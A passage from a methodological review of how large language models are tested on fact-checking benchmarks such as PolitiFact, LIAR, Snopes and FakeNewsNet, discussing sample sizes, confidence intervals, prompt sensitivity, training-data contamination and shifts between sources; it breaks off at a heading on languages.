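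DeVerna and colleagues used 6,137 claims, enough to detect much smaller differences, of about 0.02 in macro F1 even without a paired test. The 0.03 drop from the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking is therefore probably real, while o3-mini's 0.01 lead over GPT-4o may be due to chance.

### The rarest label sets the limit

A test can be less precise than its total number of claims suggests. Of the 154 claims in He and colleagues' final set, fact-checkers had refuted 105, found too little evidence on 30 and supported only 19. Classifying one more supported claim correctly therefore raises a model's recall on that label by 5.3 points. If a model gets about half of the 19 right, the confidence interval for its recall is about ±22 points.

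He and colleagues rank the models by macro F1, which gives the 19 supported claims as much weight as the 105 refuted ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores highest at 55.9%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 51.7%, although they ranked only fourth and fifth in accuracy. If a model labels about half the supported claims correctly, getting one more of them right adds roughly 1.3 points to its macro F1. DeepSeek-V3.2's lead could therefore depend on three or four claims, and He and colleagues report no confidence intervals for these scores.

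Macro F1 has no simple formula for its confidence interval, so researchers usually use the bootstrap. A program randomly draws a new set of the same size from the test claims, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. After thousands of rounds, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. He et al. used a bootstrap test to compare each model's accuracy on claims it might have answered from memory with its accuracy on other claims. Accuracy on the other claims was 8.2 points lower for GPT-5.2 and 7.8 points lower for Gemini 3.0 Flash, but only Gemini's drop was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 had fewer claims in the first group (about 150, against about 180 for Gemini), and its accuracy was closer to 50%, where sampling error is largest. The two drops are nearly the same size, so the difference in significance doesn't show that memory helped only Gemini.

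True claims are usually scarcer than false ones in fact-checked data. In *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking*, Fontana, Corso and colleagues (2025) sampled 25 true and 25 false claims for each year from 2013 to 2023. For 2024 they used 500 claims, but could find only 30 true ones. If a model's recall on those 30 claims is 50%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 68%.

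The other 470 claims make the score only somewhat more precise. Suppose the score is the average of recall on true claims and recall on false ones, and both are about 50%. With 30 true and 30 false claims, the margin of error is ±13 points. It falls to ±10 with 100 false claims and ±9 with 470. Adding more false claims would barely reduce it further, because nearly all the remaining error comes from the 30 true claims.

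When there are enough claims, researchers can fix the number for each label in advance. For *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023), Quelle and Bovet drew 500 claims for each of PolitiFact's six ratings, or 3,000 in all. This keeps the margin of error on each rating's recall below 4.5 percentage points. Overall accuracy on such a set doesn't reflect the mix of ratings in the archive, but anyone who knows the mix can reweight the results.

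### A test with 228 claims

In *A Comparative Analysis of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Crowdsourcing for Fact-Checking*, Bombassei De Bona, La Barbera and colleagues (2025) asked language models that could retrieve documents to rate fact-checked claims. They compared these ratings with those of crowd workers, members of the public who do small tasks online. According to DeVerna and colleagues, the test had 228 PolitiFact claims, and macro F1 ranged from 0.09 to 0.48 across models such as Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B.

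An exact confidence interval would require each model's individual answers, but a rough one can be estimated without them. If the 228 claims were spread evenly over six ratings, with 38 for each, the margin of error would be about ±0.06 at a macro F1 of 0.48 and ±0.04 at 0.09. The difference between the best and worst results would then be far too large to be luck. Two models near the top would need to be about 0.09 apart to be told apart reliably, so a difference between 0.48 and 0.43 could be due to chance unless a paired test showed otherwise.

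Even with the margin added, the lowest score of 0.09 is well below the roughly 0.17 that random guessing would get on six equally common ratings. A model usually scores that low by giving nearly every claim the same label, as the smallest Llama model did in the study by DeVerna and colleagues.

Bombassei De Bona and colleagues also found that their systems did better on newer statements, and they take this as a sign that the systems can adapt to new misinformation. The result is surprising because models should know less about recent events, although retrieval may make up for that. But comparing older and newer claims splits an already small test set. With 114 claims in each group, a gap of less than about 13 points could be due to chance.

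### Prompts, repeated runs and unusable answers

Sampling error is the easiest kind of error to calculate, which may be why researchers discuss it most. A model's score on the same claims can also change if researchers reword the prompt, rerun the test or treat broken answers differently.

The evidence on wording is mixed. Rewording the prompt changed little on PolitiFact claims. Liu argues that this is because these claims test what the model remembers, so a model that never learned a fact will get the claim wrong however the question is worded. Different prompts can then all produce the same wrong answer, so agreement between them is not evidence of accuracy.

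Prompt wording had much larger effects in two related tasks. In *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests whether models can tell genuine references from invented ones, GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate was 58% with the default prompt and 21% with a shorter one. A prompt that encouraged the model to admit uncertainty raised its share of "uncertain" answers from zero to 19%. The test had only 150 items, but chance does not explain a 37-point difference between prompts given the same items.

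*Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* (Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding an expert's definition of fake news to the prompt lowered the F1 of Qwen2.5-7B on Spanish news articles by 0.275. That drop is much larger than the sampling error, which is about 0.04 with 572 test articles. The researchers suspect that the definition conflicted with the concept of fake news the model had learned. Adding the definition made little difference for most of their other models and datasets. Testing a single prompt therefore can't show whether a score is stable across prompts.

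A model's score varies less between repeated runs on the same claims than between different samples of claims. Researchers often set the temperature to zero to make answers repeatable, but some answers still change, probably because of rounding differences and the way providers process requests in batches. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which studied models that grade other models' answers, GPT-4o mini changed its verdict between runs 13.3% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 2.8% at zero. For GPT-4.1 mini, the figures were 13.9% and 7.9%. If fact-checking is similar and 8% of answers change between runs, the score could move by five or six points either way on a test of 100 claims, and by less than one point on a test of 6,137.

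Providers also change their models. *HALLMARK* relied only on comparisons within each run because a later snapshot of its models did not reproduce the totals from the main run. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), a study of scientific claims, ran each input three times and reported the share of claims that got the same verdict every time. Few tests of political claims include such a figure, though it takes only two more runs. But repeated runs do not replace a larger test set, because three answers to each of 100 claims still have the sampling error of 100 claims.

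Models also sometimes give answers that a scoring program cannot read. Fontana and colleagues asked for a score from 0 to 100 in a fixed format. When the models checked claims with a simple prompt, 2% of Llama 3 8B's answers and 5% of Mixtral 8x7B's were unreadable. When the models also had to read a fact-checking article, these rates rose to 39% and 37% for the median prompt. Llama 3 70B's median was 7%, but its rate was nearly 30% with some prompts. A model that is right on 80% of its readable answers, but gives unreadable answers 37% of the time, has an accuracy of 80% if researchers drop the unreadable answers and about 50% if they count them as errors.

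Maggini and colleagues counted unreadable answers as wrong. DeVerna and colleagues found 1,035 badly formatted replies, 675 of them from the smallest Llama model, and had GPT-4o mini extract the labels. They checked 109 of these labels by hand, and all matched. Extracting the labels is the fairest treatment in a test of what a model knows, but an unreadable answer is still a failure for someone building an automatic system.

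Choosing the best of several prompts on the test set can also make accuracy look higher than it is. Suppose 24 prompts all have a real accuracy of 70% and each is tested on 100 claims. If their errors were unrelated, the best would score about 79% on average, by luck. Real prompts share many errors, which makes the gain smaller but doesn't reverse it. With 6,137 claims, the gain would be about one point at most.

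Fontana and colleagues tested 24 prompts on the tasks that give the model an article, and no prompt was best for every model. Their charts show the best prompt of each type, but also the average over all prompts, which avoids the bias of picking the best one. The usual safeguard is to choose the prompt using claims outside the test set. Maggini and colleagues used their training data. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025), a study of PolitiFact claims with evidence, compared seven zero-shot prompts on a validation set, a group of claims reserved for such decisions.

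*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) used prompts adjusted by hand for some models, based on a few test claims. The adjustments were meant to make the formatting consistent, which is less of a problem than tuning for accuracy. But Llama and Mixtral got different instructions from the GPT models, so differences between the models' scores may partly reflect the prompts.

Testing more claims does not help when the score depends on how researchers group the labels. *LLM-based Fact-Checking* (Fioretti, Goglia and Zimeo, 2025) tested Gemma-2, a small Google model, on 12,791 LIAR statements, enough to keep sampling error below one percentage point. The model chose the exact rating for 23% of them. Dividing the six ratings into two groups of three raised the score for the same answers to 61%, and merging the four middle ratings into one group raised it to 72%. Always choosing that middle group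 would have scored 76%, so the 72% score, though the highest, is the only one of the three that is worse than guessing.

### Why researchers still use small sets

Test sets are often small because few suitable claims are available. Fontana and colleagues began with 60,000 English-language claims, but about 90% were false under their grouping, and they collected the data in June 2024, halfway through the year. Anyone who wants recent true claims has to use a few dozen or wait for more.

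*Combining Large Language Models and Crowdsourcing* (Zeng, La Barbera and colleagues, 2024) tested ways of combining models' ratings with those of crowd workers on 120 PolitiFact statements. Each extra statement would have needed new human ratings, which are also costly. On 120 claims, a score of 70% has a margin of error of ±8 points.

The best argument for small test sets is that they can reveal large effects. GPT-4o's macro F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.90 when DeVerna and colleagues gave it summaries of PolitiFact's articles. If a model went from 5 correct answers out of 20 to 18 out of 20, the improvement would be clear without a significance test. Small sets can also disprove strong claims. If a developer promised 95% accuracy and the model got 35 of 50 claims right, the upper end of the confidence interval would be about 81%, and the promise would be false for claims of that kind.

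This defence is sound for a question such as whether evidence helps. It does not cover rankings of models that are a few points apart, or recall on 19 true claims, yet researchers tend to draw these conclusions from small tests anyway. Publishing every model's answer to every claim would take little extra work and would let other researchers run McNemar's test themselves or pool the scarce true claims from several studies.

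## Tests with claims newer than the model

In nearly all the tests so far, the claims were older than the model. PolitiFact publishes its verdicts on the open web, where developers gather much of their training text, so a model may have been trained on the verdict along with the claim. Researchers call this contamination. A contaminated score is a poor guide to how a model will handle new claims that have no verdict yet.

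A model asked whether every McDonald's french fry comes from Bill Gates's farmland might say no because its training text included PolitiFact's article, because it has information about who grows the potatoes, or because a Facebook rumour about Bill Gates sounds unlikely. All three lead to the same answer, but remembering a verdict is the only one that can't help the model judge a new claim.

Models can fail to reproduce verdicts that are on the web. PolitiFact's ratings had been online for up to 17 years when DeVerna and colleagues ran their tests, but the best model without search reached a macro F1 of only 0.38. A model may retain the gist of a fact-check but not the exact rating.

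Later knowledge can even lower a model's score. PolitiFact's ratings reflect what was known at the time, so a model trained on later news may have good reasons to disagree with an old verdict. In April 2020, for example, Facebook treated the claim that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory as false and removed posts that repeated it, but it reversed this policy in May 2021 (Lu and Setiawan 2026, *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*).

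### Where a model's knowledge stops

The obvious remedy is to use claims published after the training cutoff, but that date is inexact. OpenAI said only that "the vast majority" of GPT-4's data cuts off in September 2021. *Dated Data* (2024) estimated separate cutoffs for individual sources such as Wikipedia by giving models successive versions of the same documents and finding the version each model predicted best. For many models, that version's date differed greatly from the announced cutoff, partly because recent collections of web pages contain many old copies.

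*LLMLagBench* (2025) measured models' training cutoffs with questions about dated events. It found that the measured dates differed from the announced ones by months to years, and that a single model can have several partial cutoffs because developers add information at different stages of training. Asking the model doesn't help much either. In *CANDY* (2025), a test on Chinese misinformation, models acknowledged their cutoff less than 30% of the time on average.

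A claim published a few weeks after a model's announced training cutoff may not be new to the model. Claims published after the release of a fixed version are safer to use, because that version's training text cannot contain them.

### GPT-4 on LIAR and LIAR-New

*Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt at such a test. Its dataset, LIAR-New, contains 1,957 claims that PolitiFact fact-checked from the end of September 2021, just after GPT-4's main cutoff, to mid-November 2022. The dataset also records whether each claim has enough context for anyone to judge it. The researchers left out the 27 claims from September 2021 when they tested the models.

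The researchers asked GPT-4 to label each statement 0 for false or 1 for true, and counted the rating Half True as true. For comparison, they trained RoBERTa, a much smaller language model from 2019, on LIAR's labelled examples.

| | LIAR (2007 to 2016) | LIAR-New (2021 to 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, accuracy | 66.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-4, F1 | 66.5% | 68.8% |
| RoBERTa, accuracy | 64.7% | 75.8% |
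| RoBERTa, F1 | 64.1% | 64.0% |
| Always giving the more common answer, accuracy | 56% | 85% |

GPT-4 did no worse on the newer claims, and Pelrine and colleagues conclude that it was using general knowledge, perhaps with some educated guessing, and not just remembered labels. But the 15-point rise in accuracy is not evidence for that conclusion, because about 85% of LIAR-New's claims have one of the three false ratings, and a program that always answered "false" would have been more accurate than GPT-4. The accuracy and F1 imply that GPT-4 labelled about 85% of the false claims correctly but only about 60% of the true ones.

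The F1 scores are a better comparison, and they barely changed. But RoBERTa's F1 didn't change either, and it is a 2019 model trained for the task on claims no newer than 2016. It even did better on statements that people had judged impossible to check than on clear ones, so it was evidently relying on something other than facts. RoBERTa had no information about 2021 and still scored 64% on claims from that year, so GPT-4's 69% is weak evidence that GPT-4 was reasoning from what it knew.

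The model version mattered more than the age of the claims. The scores in the table come from the March 2023 version of GPT-4. With the same prompt, the June 2023 version got 56.0% of LIAR's statements right, ten points lower than the March version.

### Opposite trends on Snopes and PolitiFact

With a longer series of claims, researchers can see whether scores change around the cutoff. Chen, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback*, collected 9,244 PolitiFact claims from June 2015 to August 2024 and 3,212 Snopes claims from January 2016 to October 2024. They tested several models without search, including GPT-4o (cutoff October 2023) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (cutoff November 2023).

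The researchers told the model that the date was 26 March 2024 and asked it to rate the plausibility of a news item from 1 to 10. They averaged its repeated answers and calculated the AUC. They randomly dropped claims from the larger class to make the classes equal in size.

GPT-4o scored almost perfectly on old claims from Snopes, which suggests that its training text contained the verdicts or widespread reports of them. Its scores fell for claims from around its training cutoff and later. Adding Google search results largely restored its scores, although those results may have contained Snopes's own verdicts.

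On PolitiFact, scores rose with the year of the claim and kept rising after the model's cutoff. When the prompt asked about factuality, GPT-4o's AUC was 0.775 for claims from 2015 to 2018 and 0.815 for claims from 2021 to 2024. When it asked about plausibility, the AUC rose from 0.753 to 0.822. If the scores had come from remembered verdicts, they should have been lowest for the newest claims.

The same paper reports that GPT-4o's macro F1 on LIAR, for true versus false, was 70.7% without search and 74.7% with Google. Pelrine and colleagues' best version of GPT-4 scored 68.1%. LIAR's statements had been online for at least seven years when GPT-4o was tested, yet it got about three in ten wrong. Contamination evidently helps much more with Snopes's rumours than with politicians' statements, whose ratings often depend on what the statements leave out.

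### Are recent false claims easier to spot?

Chen and colleagues think that PolitiFact's false claims have become easier to recognise without any knowledge of the events. In the examples they read, older false claims tended to exaggerate something a fact-checker could look up in public records or a voting history. Recent ones are more sensational and have less factual basis, so pattern recognition and common sense are more useful for judging them. GPT-4o's scores fit this account, since its ratings of true claims stayed about the same over the years while its ratings of false claims fell.

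The model's scores still rose over time when the speaker's name was removed or the claims were paraphrased. Removing the name made the model less accurate, while removing the date made it more accurate. RoBERTa, which has far less information about the world than GPT-4o, showed a similar pattern. It had an AUC of 0.680 when trained on claims from 2015 and tested on 2016, and 0.765 when trained on 2022 and tested on 2023 and 2024. With several hundred claims in each test, that gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

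The simplest alternative explanation is that PolitiFact now checks a different mix of claims. The share with one of the three true ratings fell from 59% in 2015 to 34% in 2024. AUC doesn't depend on that share, but it does depend on the mix within the false group. False ratings have become more common there relative to Mostly False ones, and claims that are simply wrong are easier to separate from true claims than those with some truth in them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is part of the explanation. But claims with the same rating also became less plausible to the model, so the mix can't explain everything.

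Chance could plausibly explain only the last part of the trend. The 2024 sample has just 97 claims on the true side, so that year's AUC has a margin of error of roughly ±0.06. The rise between the two four-year periods is based on far more claims and is unlikely to be due to chance.

More seriously, many new claims may concern old facts. One example Chen and colleagues give of a claim made after the cutoff is Donald Trump's statement in August 2024 that Kamala Harris cast the tie-breaking vote to hire 87,000 tax agents to go after tips. But Harris cast the tie-breaking vote for the law in question in August 2022, more than a year before GPT-4o's cutoff, and the 87,000 agents were already a familiar Republican talking point. GPT-4o could have labelled the statement false from what it had learned about the law. RoBERTa may have benefited in the same way, since its training claims from 2022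 probably included rumours that came back in 2023.

The paraphrasing test also counts against a narrow version of Chen and colleagues' explanation, in which the wording of false claims gives them away. If that were right, paraphrasing the claims should have weakened the trend, and it did not. Paraphrasing preserves a claim's content, so the models were probably responding to how unlikely the claim was given what they had learned. This ability is useful, but it works less well when the truth is surprising. It also does little to catch careful falsehoods. When Chen and colleagues tested models without search on recent news stories that GPT-4o had altered to include errors, the models did little better than chance.

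### Larger errors after the cutoff

Other before-and-after comparisons gave results closer to those for Snopes than to those for PolitiFact. In *RealFactBench* (2025), which also includes claims with images, GPT-4o's accuracy was 70% on claims from before 2024 and 49% on claims from 2025.

Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison with *VeriTaS*, a collection of 25,000 claims from 104 fact-checking organisations in 54 languages. It has 1,000 claims for every quarter from early 2020 to early 2026, many with images or videos. Models give each claim a score from −1, for false or misleading, to +1, for accurate. The researchers report the mean squared error, which is the average squared distance from the correct score. A program that always answered 0, meaning "not enough information", would have an error of at most 1.

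To compare scores before and after the models' cutoffs, the researchers used a smaller set of 100 claims per quarter, or 2,500 in all. Without search, every model made larger errors on claims from after its cutoff. The average error rose from roughly 0.6 to more than 0.8, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from around 0.3 to over 0.7. The growing share of videos, which are harder to check, can't explain all of the increase, because the error also rose for text-only claims. Fact-checkers publish few true claims, so language models wrote about half the claims in the set by correcting false ones, which is one reason to treat the results with caution.

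The models had some ability to judge new claims. On text-only claims from the first quarter of 2026, without search, Claude Opus 4.6 had an error of 0.36, GPT-5.2 of 0.57 and Gemini 3.1 Pro of 0.66. Over all kinds of claims, Claude Opus 4.6 had a smaller error than Gemini 3.1 Pro but put fewer claims in the right category (62% against 81%), apparently because it gave more cautious scores. Which model seems better therefore depends on whether the measure rewards caution.

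The evidence is mixed. Quelle and Bovet found no abrupt drop after the cutoff, and Fontana and colleagues found one only for true claims, as He and colleagues note. Claims from different years differ in more than age, which weakens all these comparisons. Topics and fact-checkers' choices also change, and either change can raise or lower a model's score.

### Hiding the names

One way around this problem is to remove details that might help the model recall a claim from its training data. Lu and Setiawan gave Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, 2,554 claims without any evidence, then the same claims with names, places and dates replaced by placeholders. The claims came from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. In one case the software mistook COVID-19 for a person, so "Russia has developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19" became a statement that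 an unnamed country has a vaccine against an unnamed person.

| Qwen3-14B | Original claims | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.0% | 67.8% |
| Macro F1 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Recall on true claims | 42% | 13% |
| Recall on false claims | 85% | 94% |

The model answered "false" more often, and its recall on true claims fell sharply. Accuracy hardly changed because about 68% of the claims were false. The model's probability of "true" for the claim about the Russian vaccine went from 1.00 to 0.00.

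A masked claim is harder for anyone to check, so Lu and Setiawan repeated the test with GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model whose training text ends in December 2017, before 97.5% of the claims. Its recall on true claims rose from 39% to 69% when the names were hidden. Lu and Setiawan conclude that most of Qwen's drop came from losing access to remembered outcomes. Microsoft's phi-4, a second recent model, behaved like Qwen.

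The control is too weak for this conclusion. GPT-2-XL was right on 61% of the original claims, fewer than a program that always answered "false", so it was making almost no use of the names. Its results therefore can't show how much removing them hurts a model that does use them. Nobody could check the masked vaccine claim either, even with excellent knowledge of vaccines. The experiment shows that Qwen's correct "true" answers depended on knowing who and what a claim was about, but not whether Qwen remembered the verdicts or relied on ordinary background knowledge.

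Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LiveFact*, replace names with invented ones instead of placeholders, so that "Trump" becomes "Wannetta". They make the same change in the evidence that comes with each claim. A model that relies on this evidence should give the same answer in both versions. Their contamination measure is

SSA factor = (score on original claims − score on altered claims) × share of answers that changed × 100

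If a model's accuracy falls from 0.70 to 0.65 and 10% of its answers change, the factor is 0.05 × 0.10 × 100 = 0.5. Altering claims is a fairer test than masking, because an altered claim can still be checked. But if a model gets worse on true claims and better on false ones, as Qwen did, its accuracy hardly moves and the factor stays close to zero however many answers change. Macro F1 would show more of the change.

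The claims in *LiveFact* also come from a language model, rather than from politicians' statements chosen by fact-checkers. The model wrote 4,392 claims about news events of November 2025 for people to check.

### New claims about old facts

He and colleagues ask more directly what a model can draw on without searching. They collected 901 English claims that recognised fact-checking organisations had checked between October and December 2025. They tested six models on them, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The latest announced cutoff was August 2025, though two of the developers had published none. For each model and claim, the researchers calculated a contamination score as follows:

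1. The model writes a fact-checking article about the claim, without search.
2. GPT-4o mini extracts the statements of evidence from this article and from the professional fact-check.
3. A program measures how similar each statement in the model's article is to each statement in the professional one, and pairs them up so that the total similarity is as high as possible. It can use each statement only once.
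4. The program divides that total by the number of statements in the professional article.

Suppose the professional article has three pieces of evidence and the model's article has two, and the best pairing gives similarities of 0.9 and 0.6. The score is (0.9 + 0.6) ÷ 3 = 0.5. The piece of evidence the model left out counts as zero, and a longer article doesn't raise the score unless it covers more of the professional evidence.

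He and colleagues measured similarity in three ways, one based on matching words and two based on meaning. They flagged a claim as potentially contaminated only if all three scores passed a threshold. For the two measures of meaning, they chose a threshold of 0.6 because it agreed best with the judgements of two trained annotators on 180 claims. One measure agreed with the annotators on 76% of claims and the other on 82%, so each is often wrong on its own, though requiring all three scores to pass should remove some false flags.

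Between 17% and 29% of the claims passed all three thresholds, depending on the model. One was that Barron Trump, the president's youngest son, had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. The claim appeared in November 2025, so nobody could have checked it earlier. But he was born in March 2006, and senators must be at least 30, so he would be too young. The models' articles combined these two facts, as the professional fact-check did. The facts show that he couldn't serve, which makes an announcement very unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

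Other flagged claims were old ones that somebody had recently repeated. One said that an English town had cancelled its New Year's fireworks so that a walrus could sleep, which Scarborough did in 2022. Another concerned a law on emergency rooms that Ronald Reagan signed in 1986.

He and colleagues then let the models search the web and compared their verdicts on the flagged claims with those on the rest.

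| Model | Announced cutoff | Claims flagged | Macro F1, flagged claims | Macro F1, other claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | August 2025 | 17% | 57.7% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | January 2025 | 20% | 61.2% | 49.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | None | 20% | 54.8% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | January 2025 | 23% | 61.1% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | October 2023 | 23% | 56.4% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | None | 29% | 57.5% | 47.2% |

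Every model did worse on unflagged claims than on flagged ones, by 2 to 11 points. The models could search, so they could look for evidence even when they did not remember an answer. Qwen3.5-122B and Gemini 3.0 Pro changed the angle of their searches less often on flagged claims. Qwen did so 0.89 times per flagged claim and 1.24 times per unflagged claim. A model that already knows the facts seems to find the right pages sooner.

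Contamination would raise a model's overall score by much less than the 11-point gap, because only a minority of claims were flagged. Qwen's accuracy was 74.6% on the flagged 29% of claims and 63.7% on the rest. Its overall accuracy was therefore about 66.9%, three points above its accuracy on unflagged claims. For GPT-5.2, the same calculation gives a difference of only 1.4 points.

Even this difference may not be entirely due to memory. He and colleagues checked that the two groups of claims were similar in topic and style, but not in difficulty. A search about a 1986 law returns plenty of good pages, while a search about a video from last week may return none, so even a model with no memory would probably do better on the flagged claims. Testing that would require a control like Lu and Setiawan's, but with a competent model that can search and has a much earlier cutoff.

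GPT-4o mini comes closest to such a control, but its result is a problem for the method. Its training cutoff was two years before the claims appeared, yet the program flagged more claims for it than for GPT-5.2, whose cutoff was only weeks before. The score therefore seems to depend heavily on facts that have been public for years, and perhaps on how each model writes its articles, rather than on how recent the model's training text is.

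### Is knowing the facts beforehand cheating?

He and colleagues call a claim contaminated if the model can supply the fact-checkers' evidence without looking anything up. This definition suits their purpose of measuring how well systems find and weigh evidence, because a model that already has the evidence skips most of that work.

The label is odd for someone who wants to know whether a claim is true. A journalist who rejects the story about Barron Trump because she knows that senators must be 30 is doing her job well, not cheating. Combining two old facts to refute a new claim is also much closer to judgement than to recall. A test that excludes all such claims leaves out part of what fact-checkers do and makes models look worse than they would be in use.

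If the model reproduced PolitiFact's verdict on a claim, its answer is not evidence that it can judge other claims. If it used background knowledge, the ability should carry over to new claims about the same subjects until the facts change. For old claims, He and colleagues' score doesn't distinguish between these two cases, because the model's article may draw on a published fact-check. For claims made after the training cutoff, a high score is more likely to reflect background knowledge, unless a fact-checker had already checked an earlier version of the rumour.

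The share of claims that older knowledge can settle is therefore useful to know. In He and colleagues' set it was between a sixth and a third, under a strict requirement that the model reproduce most of the professional evidence. The share that a model could label correctly from weaker hints is probably higher, and the share for PolitiFact claims may be higher still, since politicians repeat their claims.

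True claims about new events are still the hardest for a model without search to judge. It can reject many false rumours because they are unlikely, but this doesn't help it recognise true claims that are surprising. In Chen and colleagues' test, for example, GPT-4o gave low plausibility scores to true reports about Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s presidential campaign. A test made up mostly of false claims would hardly reveal this weakness.

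Tests with claims newer than the model are hard to maintain. As new models come out, some of the claims become too old, and Rothermel and colleagues consider only the newest quarter of their collection generally suitable for comparing models. PolitiFact alone checks too few true claims to supply such a test for long.

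## Tests across sources, languages and kinds of text

Claims in a test and claims in actual use can differ in speaker, subject, length and language as well as age. Researchers call such differences domain shift. The term comes from work on trained classifiers, where it refers to differences between the texts a classifier learned from and the texts it later has to label. For example, a classifier trained on LIAR has learned which words tend to go with PolitiFact's False ratings, which is of little help in judging a story about a film star's wedding.

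A zero-shot model has had no task-specific training, but its benchmark score can still be a poor guide to its accuracy elsewhere. Its training text probably includes far more about American politics in English than about Serbian economic policy. Researchers may also have chosen the prompt, or the cut-off between true and false, because it worked on the benchmark.

A model's accuracy depends partly on the mix of true and false claims in the test. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 89% in the test by Chuai and colleagues, where nine claims in ten were false. If only one in ten had been false, its accuracy would have been about 69%, even if it had judged true claims and false claims as well as before.

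### Two tests called PolitiFact

Many papers report a score "on PolitiFact", but the name covers two different tests. One uses short claims with their Truth-O-Meter ratings, as LIAR does. The other uses news articles from FakeNewsNet, a collection with labels based on PolitiFact and GossipCop, a website that rated celebrity news. Each article is labeled simply real or fake.

The PolitiFact part of FakeNewsNet is small. Li, Zhang and Malthouse (2024), in *Large Language Model Agent for Fake News Detection*, had 783 PolitiFact articles for training classifiers (456 real and 327 fake) and tested on 100. For GossipCop, they had 6,470 training articles. The version of the whole collection that Maggini and colleagues used has 23,196 items, 74% of them true.

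According to *Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024), FakeNewsNet takes PolitiFact's rating of one claim and applies it to the entire article that contains the claim. An article with nine correct statements and one false one can therefore count as fake. Fact-checkers mostly examine falsehoods, so the collection adds real articles from a few mainstream publishers. A program can then score well by learning to tell publishers apart.

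*ZoFia* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods that need no training on labelled articles. The paper's own system, also called ZoFia, runs on existing language models and did best. It looks up the main people and organisations in an article on the web and in Wikipedia. The search covers only pages from before the article's publication date and leaves out the fact-checkers' own sites. Several copies of the model then analyse the writing style, the logic and the individual claims. After that, one copy generates arguments that the article is real, another generates arguments that it is fake, and a third chooses the label. With DeepSeek-V3 as the model, ZoFia labelled 91.5% of the PolitiFact articles correctly.

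That figure does not contradict the 42% that o1 scored on PolitiFact claims, because the tasks were different. ZoFia chose between two labels and had a whole article and a search engine, while o1 chose among six labels and had a sentence or two to read.

ZoFia's 91.5% accuracy on articles needs to be compared with a baseline. If Wu and colleagues calculated macro F1 in the usual way, that accuracy and the macro F1 of 87.9% together imply that at least 73% of the articles had the same label, so a program that always gave that label would be right at least that often. DeepSeek-V3 alone was right 79% of the time, which may be only slightly better.

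The macro F1 reported for DeepSeek-V3 alone, 40.2%, cannot come from the usual formula, because with two labels an accuracy of 79% implies a macro F1 of at least 44%. Perhaps the average included a third label for undecided answers. The rise in accuracy from 79% to 91.5% is therefore a better measure of what ZoFia adds than the rise in F1 from 40% to 88%. With GPT-4o mini in place of DeepSeek-V3, accuracy rose only from 73.6% to 75.3%.

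### The same prompt on politics, gossip and rumours

Li and colleagues ran one of the few comparisons that kept the model and the prompt fixed and changed only the source. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo 100 items each from the PolitiFact articles, from GossipCop and from a set of Snopes rumours, and asked whether each was real or fake. With the plain prompts, the model saw only the headline.

They also built FactAgent, a system that asks the same model a series of narrower questions. It asks whether the wording is sensational, whether the headline has spelling mistakes or words in capitals, and whether the story contradicts common sense or is politically slanted. It also asks whether other sites contradict the story and whether it comes from a website with a good reputation. The model then goes through a checklist and reaches a verdict.

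| Method | PolitiFact articles | GossipCop | Snopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, plain prompt | 73% | 61% | 62% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, chain-of-thought prompt | 63% | 64% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, question about sensational wording only | 83% | 69% | 68% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, web search only | 78% | 66% | 73% |
| BERT, trained on labelled headlines from the same source | 85% | 79% | 63% |
| FactAgent, all steps | 88% | 83% | 75% |

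The plain prompt did 12 points better on PolitiFact articles than on GossipCop articles. With 100 items from each source, chance could just about explain a gap of that size, and the gap disappeared with the chain-of-thought prompt. But Wu and colleagues found that three newer models, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-32B, also did worse on GossipCop when tested without retrieval. DeepSeek-V3 was right on 79% of PolitiFact articles and 61% of GossipCop articles. Part of the gap may come from different shares of real and fake articles in the two sets, but the articles' subject probably matters too.

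Celebrity gossip is hard to check because the answer often depends on private plans, which a language model may have no way to know even if it has learned a great deal about the people involved. One GossipCop story claimed, citing an unnamed source, that the actors Jamie Foxx and Katie Holmes were getting ready to marry, perhaps in Paris. Wu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 the story along with search results and asked it to reason step by step. The results confirmed that the two had a discreet relationship, and the model took this as support for the wedding, although Foxx's representative had denied the rumour.

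Unlike the others, the Snopes items also come without the address of the website that published them, so neither a model nor a classifier can use the publisher's reputation. BERT beat the plain prompt by 12 points on PolitiFact articles and by 18 on GossipCop, but by only one on Snopes.

The table also shows that the PolitiFact articles require little fact-checking. GPT-3.5-turbo classified 83% of them correctly when it looked only for sensational wording, compared with 78% when it used web searches. Some headlines make no claim, such as "'That '70s Show' turns 20: Where are they now?", one of the real items, from the *USA Today* website. FactAgent labelled it real because the site is generally trustworthy, the headline is calm and well phrased, and no other site contradicts it. These are sensible reasons to trust a newspaper, but they would not help in checking a politician's statement about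 Medicaid.

### Thirty languages

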